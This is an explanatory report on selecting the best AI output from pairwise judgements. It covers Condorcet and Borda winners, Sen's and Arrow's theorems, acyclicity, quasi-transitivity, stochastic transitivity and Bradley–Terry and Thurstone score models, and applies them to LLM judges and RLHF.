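# Choosing the Best Output from Pairwise Comparisons: Transitivity, Acyclicity and Cardinal Scores

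## What does it mean to choose the best output from pairwise comparisons?

In a pairwise comparison, a judge looks at two items and says which is better. Choosing from pairwise comparisons means picking one item from a larger set using only these judgements. With language models, a model typically produces several outputs for a single prompt, a judge compares some or all of them in pairs, and a procedure uses the verdicts to select one output to return. The judge may be a human rater or another AI model.

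The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* recounts how Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet argued over this problem in the eighteenth century. In their version, the judges were voters and the outputs were election candidates. Much of the vocabulary comes from that argument.

In AI, this problem comes up at several stages. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, sample eight answers to the same mathematics or chess problem and have AI judges compare them in a knockout tournament, and the system returns the winner. Developers also use comparisons in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, raters pick the better of two responses to a prompt. The developer fits a scoring function (the reward model)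 to their picks, then trains the language model further to favour high-scoring outputs. Comparisons can also rank whole models, often with the Elo ratings used in chess, as *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) describes. The arithmetic is the same as for ranking single answers.

### Why judges compare instead of rating

A developer could ask the judge to score each output out of ten and return the one with the highest score. With human raters, there is a good practical reason to ask for comparisons instead. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between video clips a second or two long, and found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*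 (2026) similarly found that people rating picture captions worked faster and agreed with one another more when comparing. Guan and Du compare this to an optometrist asking whether lens one or lens two is better, rather than what the patient's prescription should be.

For AI judges the evidence is mixed. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) had models judge two specific dimensions of written advice. To reach a reliability of 0.8, separate scores needed about seven judge calls per candidate, while comparisons with a human reference answer needed 1.6. For the quality of the advice, though, separate scores were more reliable. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found a weakness in comparisons. When they rewrote the answer an AI judge had liked less to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, the judge's preference flipped in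 about 35 percent of cases when it compared the answers and in 9 percent when it scored them separately. Their judges were open-weight models from 2024, so the exact figures may be out of date, but seeing two texts side by side could plausibly draw any judge's attention to their differences, including irrelevant ones.

### What a verdict can be

If a judge comparing outputs A and B finds one better, that is a strict preference, and the better output beats the other. If the judge finds them equally good, they tie. If there is no verdict, because nobody asked for one or because the judge could not decide, the comparison is missing.

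The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes ties from missing comparisons. A tie is a judgement that two options are equal in value, whereas a missing comparison leaves the question open, sometimes permanently. Its example is a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct, but who does not think the two losses equal. Christiano and colleagues treated ties and missing comparisons differently in their data. When a rater marked two clips as equally good, they recorded half a vote for each, and when a rater could not compare them, they dropped the pair. Guan and Du let each AI judge answer "no preference", counted that answer for neither side, and tossed a coin if the remaining votes were evenly split.

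A low rate of ties may reflect the judge more than the outputs. Tripathi and colleagues built pairs in which both answers followed every formatting instruction, so a tie was the right verdict on that criterion. Their four AI judges declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent of comparisons. When the same judges scored the answers one at a time, they gave both the same score in 85 to 93 percent of cases.

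Pairwise verdicts can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In mathematics, a set of verdicts that covers every pair without ties is called a tournament. It takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n outputs, or 28 for eight. Guan and Du use "tournament" for their knockout, which needs only n − 1 comparisons, or seven for eight outputs, but "knockout" is the clearer name.

### Two reasons for a win probability of 0.6

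Judgements of the same pair often vary. The win probability of A over B, written P(A ≻ B), is the chance that A beats B in a randomly drawn judgement, with a tie counting as half. A win probability of 0.6 could come from a single judge who wavers and picks A about six times in ten, or from ten people with firm opinions, six of whom prefer A and four B. If the data set doesn't record who made each judgement, the two cases are indistinguishable.

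The two cases still call for different treatment. If we question the wavering judge repeatedly and take a majority vote, we will settle on A, and we can reasonably treat the contrary answers as slips. If we question the ten people repeatedly, the same six will always prefer A and the same four will always disagree. Choosing A then makes four people accept an output they think is worse. That may be the right decision, but it involves choosing whose preference to follow rather than correcting errors.

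Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured both kinds of variation by asking two small OpenAI models to compare 29 pairs of answers, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority. On the median pair the figure was only 4 percent for one model and 6 percent for the other, but on eight of the 29 pairs it exceeded 20 percent for each. Some of this inconsistency may come from ties, since Yagubyan deliberately picked closely matched answers, and the models' separate scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten on average. Repeating the comparison corrects for the inconsistency, and eleven calls were enough, on average, for the majority to match the 50-call verdict with 95 percent probability. But the two models agreed with each other on only 76 percent of the pairs, and more calls to either would not resolve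 that disagreement.

Some systems deal with wavering by repeating each comparison. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) runs a knockout in which an AI critic judges each pair four times and the majority decides (a two–two split goes to whichever output came second). In Guan and Du's worked example, five AI judges also vote on a match, but each examines a different aspect, such as logical soundness or domain knowledge. A three–two vote there can be a disagreement between criteria, even if the panel looks like one judge from outside.

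Halpern and colleagues observe that standard RLHF treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. This is harmless when raters disagree because of haste or inattention. When they disagree because they value different things, fitting the score determines whose values prevail without anyone having to say so.

### Five raters and three outputs

Even with complete data and perfectly steady raters, "best" can mean more than one thing. If three of five raters rank three outputs A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other two rank them B, C, A, then A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example with colours.

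| Output | Win probability against A | Against B | Against C | Copeland score | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0 | 0.2 |

A is the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other output head to head with a win probability above one half. The Copeland score counts how many other outputs an output beats, so if there is a Condorcet winner, it has the highest score. Ties complicate the count, and *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) notes three sensible ways to handle them. The Borda score is an output's average win probability against the others. A scores 0.6, the average of 0.6 and 0.6, while B scores higher with 0.7, the average of 0.4 and 1.0.

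Real selection procedures give different answers on this example. A knockout that decides each match by majority returns A whatever the draw, because A wins any match it plays. *EvalAssist* (2025), a tool for evaluating outputs with AI judges, compares every pair and names the output with the highest win rate. If it pooled the judgements of these five raters, it would return B, with seven wins out of ten against six for A. Reducing each pair to a single majority verdict first would change the answer to A, because the win rate would then be the Copeland score divided by n − 1. Reward models fitted to the raw judgements tend to favour B, according to Maura-Rivero and colleagues.

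The Copeland and Borda winners also differ in real data. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) drew many sets of win probabilities from an evaluation of search-engine rankers, and the two winners were the same in only 51 percent of the sets.

### The case for A and the case for B

The argument for A is that a majority of raters put it first and that it would beat any other output head to head. B's lead also depends, oddly, on the presence of C, which no rater ranks first and all five rank below B. Without C, A wins on either count, by 0.6 to 0.4.

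The argument for B starts with the fact that two raters rank A last, while none ranks B last. The Copeland score counts a 3–2 win the same as a 5–0 win, so it ignores the unanimity of the only judgment all five raters share. Someone who wants an output that does well with all the raters has reason to count margins, as the Borda score does.

Donald Saari has a further argument against always choosing the Condorcet winner, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on voting illustrates with an example Condorcet gave in 1785. Among 81 voters, A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, but B has the higher Borda total, 109 points to 101. Saari points out that 33 of the voters fall into two balanced groups, within which every candidate comes first, second and last equally often. He argues that such groups favour nobody and should cancel out. Of the remaining 48 voters, 28 put B first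 and A second and 20 do the reverse, so B wins clearly. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki later proved that no rule can both cancel balanced groups and always elect the Condorcet winner. The five raters above contain no balanced group, so B's claim there rests on margins alone.

The encyclopedia calls the dispute unsettled, and it is hard to see how a theorem could settle it, because the two sides want different things from a winner. The "best" output therefore needs a definition before anyone can test whether the judgements support it. More consistent judgements would not have removed this need, since each of the five raters already has a consistent ranking, and so does the majority, which puts A above B above C.

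A small change to the rankings can remove the Condorcet winner. If one of the three raters who favour A moves C from last place to first, A beats B by 3 to 2, B beats C by 4 to 1, and C beats A by 3 to 2. The majority preference is then cyclic, although no individual rater's is, and every output has a Copeland score of 1. B still has the highest Borda score, at 0.6.

What, then, must hold of the judgements for a choice to make sense? Possibly very little. A person who knows that she prefers one of five objects to the other four has no need to rank those four. The candidate assumptions run from weakest to strongest, and for a finite set of outputs with no missing comparisons each one implies those before it:

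1. Some output is undominated, meaning that no other output beats it; in a tournament, where nothing ties, such an output is the Condorcet winner.
2. The judgements are acyclic: no chain of strict preferences leads from an output back to itself, even among the poor outputs that nobody would return.
3. The judgements are transitive, so that if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C, and all the outputs fall into one ranking with ties allowed.
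4. Each output has a cardinal score, a number whose differences carry meaning, so that one can say how much better A is than B as well as that it is better.

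## When is there a best output at all?

If a judge compares all 28 pairs of eight outputs, with ties allowed, there may still be no best output, meaning one judged at least as good as all the others. The economist Amartya Sen showed that, provided every pair has a verdict, every non-empty finite set of outputs has a best member exactly when strict preference is acyclic.

Acyclicity is enough to guarantee a best output in a finite set. If we start from any output and keep moving to one that beats it, we can never return to an earlier output, because that would complete a cycle. Since the set is finite, we must eventually reach an output that no other beats. Every pair has a verdict, so this output wins or ties against each of the others and is therefore at least as good as all of them.

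For the converse, suppose there is a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Then the set {A, B, C} has no best member, because each one loses to another. The same argument applies to longer cycles.

This proof doesn't use transitivity. If the walk goes from D to C to B to A, we know that D doesn't beat A, because that would create a cycle, but we don't know that A beats D. Ruling out cycles is enough for a best output to exist, but not always enough for a simple procedure to find it.

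### Missing comparisons

*Rationalizability of Choice Functions on General Domains Without Full Transitivity* (Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura, 2001) defines two meanings of "best". A greatest element is at least as good as everything in the set. A maximal element, which this report calls an undominated output, loses to nothing in the set. If every pair has a verdict, the two definitions pick out the same outputs, since an output that doesn't lose must win or tie. If A and B both beat C but nobody has compared A with B, then A and B are both undominated and neither is greatest.

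Acyclicity still guarantees an undominated output when some pairs have not been compared, because only the last step of the upward walk needs a full set of verdicts. With few comparisons, though, the guarantee may be of little use, because an output that has not been compared with any other is undominated.

If a judge's full preferences are acyclic and every match has a strict winner, the champion of a knockout is a best output, even though it may never meet some of the others. With eight outputs, the champion plays three matches and never meets four of the other outputs. Going by the recorded verdicts alone, it is the only undominated output, because every other output has lost a match. A chain of wins also runs from the champion down to each output it never met. If one of those outputs beat the champion, the chain would close into a cycle. Acyclicity rules this out, so the champion beats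 or ties each of them. Transitivity would add only that the champion beats them all. The argument can fail if some matches end in ties.

### One set of outputs, or every subset

Sen's theorem is about every finite set, but a single fixed set can have a best output even when the verdicts contain a cycle. Suppose A beats D, E and F, while D beats E, E beats F and F beats D. A is still the best of the four, despite the cycle among the others.

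Subsets still matter. Quartieri (2021), in *Existence of maximals via right traces*, quotes the economist Mark Walker's 1977 remark that we usually want a maximal element in each set of a family. Walker had in mind consumers, whose affordable options change with prices and income. A set of outputs can change too. If a safety filter removes A after the judge has finished, only D, E and F remain, and each loses to one of the others.

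Whether we find A also depends on the procedure. An upward walk that starts at D could go to F, then E, then D again, and never reach A. But if we go through the outputs one at a time, compare each with the current winner, and keep whichever wins, we always end with A, because A beats every other output.

### Acyclicity and transitivity coincide when nothing ties

In a tournament, where every pair has a strict winner, acyclicity and transitivity are equivalent. Suppose A beats B and B beats C. If C beat A, there would be a cycle, so acyclicity implies that A beats C, as transitivity requires. Conversely, transitivity always rules out cycles, because applying it repeatedly along a cycle would imply that an output beats itself.

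A similar argument shows that we need only check triples for cycles in a tournament. If there is a cycle of four or more outputs, we can compare one of them with the output two places further on. If the later output wins, these two and the one between them form a cycle of three. If the earlier output wins, we can skip the one between them and get a shorter cycle. Repeating this eventually gives a cycle of three.

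Acyclicity is therefore weaker than transitivity only where there are ties or missing comparisons. This makes it less useful for judges that rarely declare ties, like the four AI judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested. When an odd number of raters each rank the outputs without ties, a simple majority vote never ties either, so its verdicts are either transitive or contain a cycle.

Forcing a judge to pick a winner between equally good outputs can create cycles. Suppose there are three such outputs and the judge in effect tosses a coin for each pair. Two of the eight possible patterns of verdicts are cycles, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time. With eight equally good outputs, the chance that one of them beats all the others is 8/2⁷, or one in sixteen. These cycles do no harm, since any of the outputs would be a fine choice, but a test for cycles would make the judge look very inconsistent.

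### Ties that don't carry over

Full transitivity requires that if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C. Sensible people violate this. In 1956 Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, described a row of several hundred cups of coffee, each with a trace more sugar than the one before. A drinker can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so every neighbouring pair is a tie. She can still tell the first cup from the last and may strongly prefer the first. The same could happen with a long series of edits to an answer, each too small for a rater to notice.

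The drinker's preferences do satisfy a weaker condition, which Sen calls quasi-transitivity. It requires strict preference to be transitive, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, but ties need not be transitive. Quasi-transitivity implies acyclicity, because a transitive chain of wins can't return to its start. The converse is false. Small panels of raters can produce preferences that are acyclic but not quasi-transitive, and others that are quasi-transitive but not fully transitive.

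Suppose a panel of five raters declares a tie between two outputs unless all five prefer the same one. Three raters rank the outputs C, A, B, from best to worst, and two rank them A, B, C. All five put A above B, so A beats B. They split 3 to 2 on the other two pairs, so C ties with both A and B. These verdicts are quasi-transitive but not transitive, since B ties with C and C ties with A, but B loses to A. The undominated outputs are A and C.

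Another panel of five requires only four votes for a win. Three raters rank the outputs A, B, C, one ranks them C, A, B, and one ranks them B, C, A. A beats B by 4 to 1 and B beats C by 4 to 1, but A leads C by only 3 to 2, so those two tie. These verdicts are acyclic but not quasi-transitive, because quasi-transitivity would require A to beat C. A is the only undominated output.

### How breaking a tie can lose the best output

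Many selection procedures keep only one output from each match. Suppose the four-vote panel compares A with C first. A and C tie, and C wins the coin toss. C then loses to B, so the procedure returns B, even though the panel prefers A to B by 4 to 1.

Keeping both outputs after a tie works in this case, but not for every order of comparison. Here A and C both go forward, B joins them, and A is the only one of the three that loses to neither of the others. If the panel compares A with B first, it discards B. A then ties with C, and both survive. C shouldn't have survived, because B beats it, but the panel discarded B before comparing the two.

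With the unanimous panel, keeping every survivor gives the right answer whatever the order of comparisons, because some survivor beats each discarded output. Strict preference is transitive, so if A eliminates B and D later eliminates A, D also beats B and everything B would have beaten. Discarding B therefore can't let an output survive that should be eliminated.

Keeping a single champion can still return a worse output with the unanimous panel. If A ties with C and loses the coin toss, and C then ties with B and loses the coin toss, the procedure returns B, although all five raters prefer A to B.

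The table gives the possible results for both panels, with a star on any output that loses to one of the other two.

| Order of comparison | Four votes, one champion | Four votes, all survivors | Unanimous, one champion | Unanimous, all survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, then C | A or C* | A and C* | A or C | A and C |
| A and C, then B | A or B* | A | A, C or B* | A and C |
| B and C, then A | A | A | A or C | A and C |

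If the order is random and a fair coin settles ties, the one-champion procedure returns a starred output with probability 1/3 for the four-vote panel and 1/12 for the unanimous panel. Longer chains of ties can lead to worse choices. If Luce's cups arrive in order of sweetness and each new cup wins its tie, the procedure starts with the cup the drinker likes most and returns the one she likes least.

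When outputs arrive one at a time and verdicts are quasi-transitive, letting the current champion win ties is a simple way to end with an undominated output, meaning one that no other output beats. Under this rule, each new champion strictly beats the previous one. Strict wins are transitive, so the final champion beats every earlier champion. Any output Y that never became champion failed to beat some champion X. If X is the final champion, Y doesn't beat it. Otherwise, the final champion beats X, so if Y beat the final champion, it would also beat X, which it doesn't.

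The fix doesn't help when verdicts are merely acyclic. If the four-vote panel sees C, then A, then B, C ties with A and keeps its place, then loses to B. The fix also has no clear counterpart in a knockout, where neither output is the reigning champion.

Full transitivity removes the problem because anything that beats one of two tied outputs also beats the other. A procedure can therefore keep one champion and break ties arbitrarily. The knockouts in Guan and Du and in *Escaping the Verifier* both break ties this way. If one output beats all the others, both knockouts will return it. Otherwise, they are guaranteed to return an undominated output only if ties are transitive.

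### Path independence and Sen's conditions

The same question arises when a developer splits the outputs into batches, picks the best from each batch, and then chooses among the winners. Does the split affect the result? Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, studied the condition that it should not. Write C(S) for the set of outputs chosen from a set S, which may have several members if there are ties. Path independence requires, for any two sets S and T, that

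C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T)).

If the choice function picks the undominated outputs, the four-vote panel violates this condition. It chooses A from {A, B} and then both outputs from {A, C}, but it chooses only A from all three at once. The unanimous panel satisfies the condition.

Path independence belongs to a family of conditions that compare choices from different sets. Sen's three are the best known:

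- Alpha: if the choice from a set includes an output, so does the choice from any smaller set that contains that output.
- Gamma: if the choices from two sets both include an output, so does the choice from their union.
- Beta: if the choice from a set includes two outputs, then the choice from any larger set includes both of them or neither.

*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009) illustrates a violation of alpha with someone who picks apple pie over brownies but switches to brownies on hearing that chocolate mousse is also available. Choosing the output with the highest Borda score can also violate alpha. In the earlier example of five raters and three outputs, B has the highest score, but A scores higher than B once C is removed.

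Not every violation is a mistake. In Sen's own example, retold by Brandt and Harrenstein, a modest guest won't take the largest slice of cake, so her choice depends on which other slices are there. They reply that she is really choosing among combinations of a slice for herself and slices left for others. Similarly, a developer might want an output that differs from the others on offer, and pairwise verdicts on quality alone would then leave out part of what the developer wants.

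Sen proved in 1971 that a rule always chooses the undominated outputs of some fixed pairwise relation exactly when it satisfies alpha and gamma. The relation must be acyclic, because a cycle would leave some sets with no undominated output. Kenneth Arrow had shown in 1959 that the relation can be complete and transitive exactly when choices satisfy a stronger condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, if a subset contains any of the outputs chosen from the full set, exactly those outputs are chosen from the subset. Gray explains in the course slides *Choice Functions and Revealed Preference* that alpha and beta together are equivalent to this axiom.

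Quasi-transitivity is weaker than transitivity and stronger than acyclicity. Brandt and Harrenstein cite Thomas Schwartz's result that a rule picks the undominated outputs of a quasi-transitive relation exactly when it satisfies alpha, gamma and one more condition. The extra condition is that removing unchosen outputs must not cause a new output to be chosen. The four-vote panel violates it, because C is chosen once B is removed. Alpha and the extra condition together are equivalent to path independence, so a rule that picks the undominated outputs of a pairwise relation is path independent exactly when the relation is quasi-transitive.

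| Verdicts (no gaps) | Conditions on choices | A procedure that always returns an undominated output |
|---|---|---|
| Acyclic | Alpha and gamma | Compare every pair before discarding anything |
| Quasi-transitive | Gamma and path independence | Choose in batches, keeping every survivor |
| Transitive | Alpha and beta | Keep one champion and break ties in any way |

Beta adds the requirement that outputs tied for best in one set be either both chosen or both rejected when that set is enlarged. A procedure can then safely discard either of them. The unanimous panel violates beta because it chooses both B and C from {B, C}, where they tie, but chooses C and not B once A is added.

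### Infinitely many outputs

A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a length limit has finitely many possible outputs, so Sen's theorem applies to the full set. Without a length limit, acyclicity doesn't guarantee an undominated output. If a judge always prefers the longer of two answers, its verdicts contain no cycle, but every answer loses to a longer one. Quartieri gives a simpler example, in which each whole number loses only to the next.

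The usual remedy is to assume compactness and continuity. A set is compact if, whenever a collection of open sets covers it, finitely many of them do. In ordinary space, the compact sets are the closed and bounded ones. Continuity here means that if y beats x, it also beats everything close enough to x. Theodore Bergstrom proved in *Maximal elements of Acyclic Relations on Compact Sets* (1975) that a continuous acyclic relation has a maximal element on any compact set, and Walker proved a similar result in 1977.

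The proof reduces to the finite case. Suppose every option in a compact set loses to another. For each option y, the set of options that y beats is open, and these open sets together cover the whole set. By compactness, finitely many of them are enough to cover it. Each y that defines one of these finitely many sets also lies in one of them, so it loses to another y on the same finite list. A finite list in which every option loses to another must contain a cycle.

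In *The Existence of Choice Functions*, Mukherji (1977) stated that if the options at least as good as y form a closed set for every option y, acyclicity is necessary and sufficient for every non-empty compact set to have a best element. For complete relations, this closedness condition is equivalent to requiring that the options y beats form an open set, since those are the options that are not at least as good as y.

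Other kinds of continuity may not guarantee a best output. Salonen and Vartiainen (2010), in *On the existence of undominated elements of acyclic relations*, consider a circle of radius one on which each point loses to the point one unit clockwise along the edge. The circumference is 2π, which is irrational, so no whole number of steps leads back to the start and there is no cycle. The circle is compact and the relation is closed (a limit of winning pairs is itself a winning pair), yet every point loses to another. The argument above fails because each point beats exactly one other point and none of that point's neighbours.

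### What it takes for a panel to avoid cycles

A panel's verdicts can cycle even when each rater has a transitive ranking. We can rule out cycles by choosing a voting rule that always produces a transitive collective ranking, but Arrow's impossibility theorem (1951) severely limits the choice. If such a rule handles every possible combination of individual rankings of three or more options, respects unanimous preferences, and decides each pair using only how the raters rank that pair, then one rater is a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail.

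Weakening transitivity helps only partly. Allan Gibbard showed that if the collective verdicts need only be quasi-transitive, Arrow's other conditions lead to an oligarchy, a group that gets its way when its members agree and whose members can each block a win. The unanimous panel is an oligarchy of all five raters. If the verdicts need only be acyclic, more rules become possible, but vetoes tend to return as the number of options grows. Julian Blau and Rajat Deb proved that when there are at least as many options as raters, someone must have a veto, provided the rule treats all options alike and extra support never hurts an option. *Acyclic social choice from finite sets* (Banks, 1995) derives this theorem and several related ones from a general characterisation of acyclic voting rules. Brandt and Harrenstein quote Sen's view that arbitrary power "lingers in one form or another" as long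 as we require some regularity, such as the absence of cycles.

Kenjiro Nakamura's 1979 theorem shows how many outputs a voting rule can compare and still guarantee that at least one is unbeaten. Call a group of raters winning if its members can make one output beat another by agreeing. The rule's Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning groups such that no rater belongs to all of them. For a finite set of outputs, every possible combination of rankings leaves at least one unbeaten if and only if there are fewer outputs than the Nakamura number.

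To derive the bound, suppose a panel of n raters requires q votes for a win and k outputs form a cycle. At least q raters support each of the k wins, so at most n − q don't. If k(n − q) is less than n, at least one rater must have supported every win. That rater's own ranking would then contain a cycle, which is impossible. So a cycle needs at least n/(n − q) outputs, and the Nakamura number is this figure rounded up.

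With five raters and three votes needed to win, the Nakamura number is 3, so an unbeaten output is guaranteed only in a choice between two. With four votes needed, the number is 5, which extends the guarantee to four outputs. Five outputs can form a cycle. If the raters rank them ABCDE, BCDEA, CDEAB, DEABC and EABCD, then A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, D beats E and E beats A, each by 4 to 1. If a win needs all five votes, the guarantee holds for any number of outputs, but every rater has a veto.

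To guarantee an undominated output among m outputs for every possible set of rankings, a developer must require more than (m − 1)/m of the votes for one output to beat another. For eight outputs, that means more than seven-eighths, or at least 88 of 100 raters. If five equal judges vote on each pair of those outputs, all five must agree, which gives each judge a veto. But a bare majority may well produce an undominated output for the rankings that raters actually have.

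A veto here turns a win into a tie but doesn't remove an output from consideration. If five judges each assess a different aspect of an answer, as in Guan and Du's example, an answer that is much better than another on four aspects and slightly worse on the fifth would only tie with it. That might be reasonable if the fifth aspect is safety. If the judges are people with different tastes, many outputs will probably tie, and the developer will still have to pick one.

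## What do transitivity and scores mean when judgements are noisy?

A majority verdict treats a 51 percent win and a 99 percent win alike. If we keep the win probabilities instead, we can ask whether the sizes of the wins fit together as well as their directions. Researchers use three versions of transitivity for this, called weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity ("stochastic" means probabilistic). Suppose that P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ C) are both at least 1/2. Each version sets a minimum for the remaining pair:

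- Weak: P(A ≻ C) ≥ 1/2
- Moderate: P(A ≻ C) ≥ min{P(A ≻ B), P(B ≻ C)}
- Strong: P(A ≻ C) ≥ max{P(A ≻ B), P(B ≻ C)}

The condition must hold for every three outputs in every order. Strong transitivity implies moderate, and moderate implies weak, because the larger of the two numbers is at least the smaller, which here is at least 1/2. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) uses a slightly stricter moderate version, in which P(A ≻ C) must exceed the smaller number unless all three probabilities are equal. No finite data set could distinguish the two versions.

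Weak stochastic transitivity is ordinary transitivity applied to majority verdicts, with a win probability of exactly 1/2 counting as a tie. It rules out more than cycles. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, A can't tie with C, because C would then have to do at least as well as B, which contradicts B beating C.

A fourth condition sets a maximum. Write Δ(A, B) for the margin P(A ≻ B) − 1/2. The stochastic triangle inequality, as Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) state it in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, requires that when A beats B and B beats C,

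Δ(A, C) ≤ Δ(A, B) + Δ(B, C).

The triangle inequality says that if A is favoured over B and B over C, then A's margin over C is at most the sum of those two margins, where a margin is the win probability minus 0.5. This condition is separate from the other three. For example, suppose A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with probability 0.6, and A beats C with probability 0.9. These probabilities satisfy strong transitivity but violate the triangle inequality, since A's margin over C is 0.4 and the other two margins add up to only 0.2.

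### An orderly ranking with strange margins

Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.9, and A beats C with probability 0.55. Weak transitivity holds, and the ranking is A, B, C. The triangle inequality also holds, since 0.05 is less than 0.8. But moderate transitivity fails because it requires A to beat C with probability at least 0.9, so strong transitivity fails too.

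Ten raters with firm, consistent rankings could not produce these numbers. One of the ten disagrees that A is better than B, and one disagrees that B is better than C. At least eight therefore hold both opinions and must put A above C, so P(A ≻ C) is at least 0.8. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives the general rule for any mixture of consistent rankings:

P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) + P(C ≻ A) ≤ 2.

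Here the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.45 = 2.25. Si also shows that, with three options, the same limit applies to raters who waver, as long as each rater's own win probabilities are moderately transitive. So at least one rater must find A and C oddly hard to tell apart.

Some AI judges do behave like this. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five language models which of two moral violations was worse, using twelve sets of seven violations. They calculated win probabilities from the probabilities each model assigned to the first token of its answer, with reasoning turned off. Weak transitivity held in 36 of the 60 combinations of model and set, but a mixture of consistent rankings could explain the win probabilities in only 13. In at least 23 combinations, the model's majority choices formed a ranking but no mixture of rankings could produce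 its win probabilities.

### Score models

Score models explain all the win probabilities with one number per output. If s(A) is the score of A, then

P(A ≻ B) = F(s(A) − s(B)),

where F, the link function, increases with the score difference and satisfies F(−x) = 1 − F(x), so that equal scores give a win probability of 1/2. According to Cattelan's review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), the two most common choices are the Bradley–Terry model, in which F(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the logistic function, and the Thurstone model, in which F is the cumulative normal distribution.

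We can model a noisy judge as one who perceives each output's score with random error and picks whichever output seems better at that moment. If the errors are independent and have equal variance, a normal distribution gives Thurstone's model, and a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve, gives the Bradley–Terry model.

Every score model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. If s(A) ≥ s(B) ≥ s(C), the score gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so it is at least as large as either. Since F is increasing, P(A ≻ C) is at least as large as both P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ C). Bradley–Terry and Thurstone also satisfy the triangle inequality, because in both models F flattens as the gap grows.

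Once we choose the link function, P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ C) determine P(A ≻ C). In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of a win, P/(1 − P), equal e raised to the score gap, so adding the gaps multiplies the odds. If A beats B with probability 0.9 and B beats C with probability 0.9, each has odds of 9 to 1. The odds that A beats C are then 81 to 1, a probability of about 0.99, instead of the 0.55 in the example. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) derives the corresponding formula for any link function. The table shows what each assumption implies for P(A ≻ C).

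| Assumption | Other pairs 0.9 and 0.9 | Other pairs 0.6 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | At least 0.5 | At least 0.5 |
| Moderate transitivity | At least 0.9 | At least 0.6 |
| Strong transitivity | At least 0.9 | At least 0.8 |
| Triangle inequality | No limit | At most 0.9 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.988 | 0.857 |
| Thurstone | 0.995 | 0.863 |

A score model assumes more than strong transitivity, even if we don't specify the link function. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove this with four outputs in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015). If P(A ≻ B) is greater than P(C ≻ D), then s(A) − s(B) is greater than s(C) − s(D). Adding s(B) − s(C) to both sides makes s(A) − s(C) greater than s(B) − s(D), so P(A ≻ C) must be at least P(B ≻ D).

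Eight raters can break this rule. For example, four might rank the outputs ABCD, two BADC, one ABDC and one CABD. A beats B by 6 to 2 and C beats D by only 5 to 3, so A should beat C at least as heavily as B beats D. But A beats C by 7 to 1, while B beats D by 8 to 0. Strong transitivity holds, yet no scores fit these results, whatever the link function.

Games can depart much further from score models. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) looks at matches in the strategy game StarCraft II, where players have several skills and strategies. In the paper's best predictive model, more than 70 percent of triples of players had a pattern that a single scale can't produce: one player beats X at least as often as they beat Y, which suggests that X is no stronger than Y, but X usually beats Y.

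### Hard comparisons and mixed tastes

Strong transitivity can fail for sensible judges. In an example that He and Natenzon attribute to the statistician L. J. Savage, a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child always prefers the same bicycle with a bell to the plain one, but still can't decide between the bicycle with the bell and the pony. Strong transitivity would require the child to always choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony. A rater could easily violate it in the same way when comparing two drafts of one answer, which differ only by a corrected typo, with a third answer that takes another approach.

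Amos Tversky and Edward Russo found this pattern in 1969 when they asked people which of two rectangles was larger. People picked the larger rectangle 85 percent of the time when the two had similar shapes, but only 67 percent of the time when their shapes differed, even though the smaller rectangle had the same area in both cases.

He and Natenzon describe such judges with a moderate utility model:

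P(A ≻ B) = F((u(A) − u(B)) / d(A, B)).

Here u is the value of an output and d measures how different two outputs are. Outputs that differ more are harder to compare, which moves the win probability closer to 1/2. Because d is a distance, the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. They prove that this model fits a set of win probabilities if and only if moderate transitivity holds.

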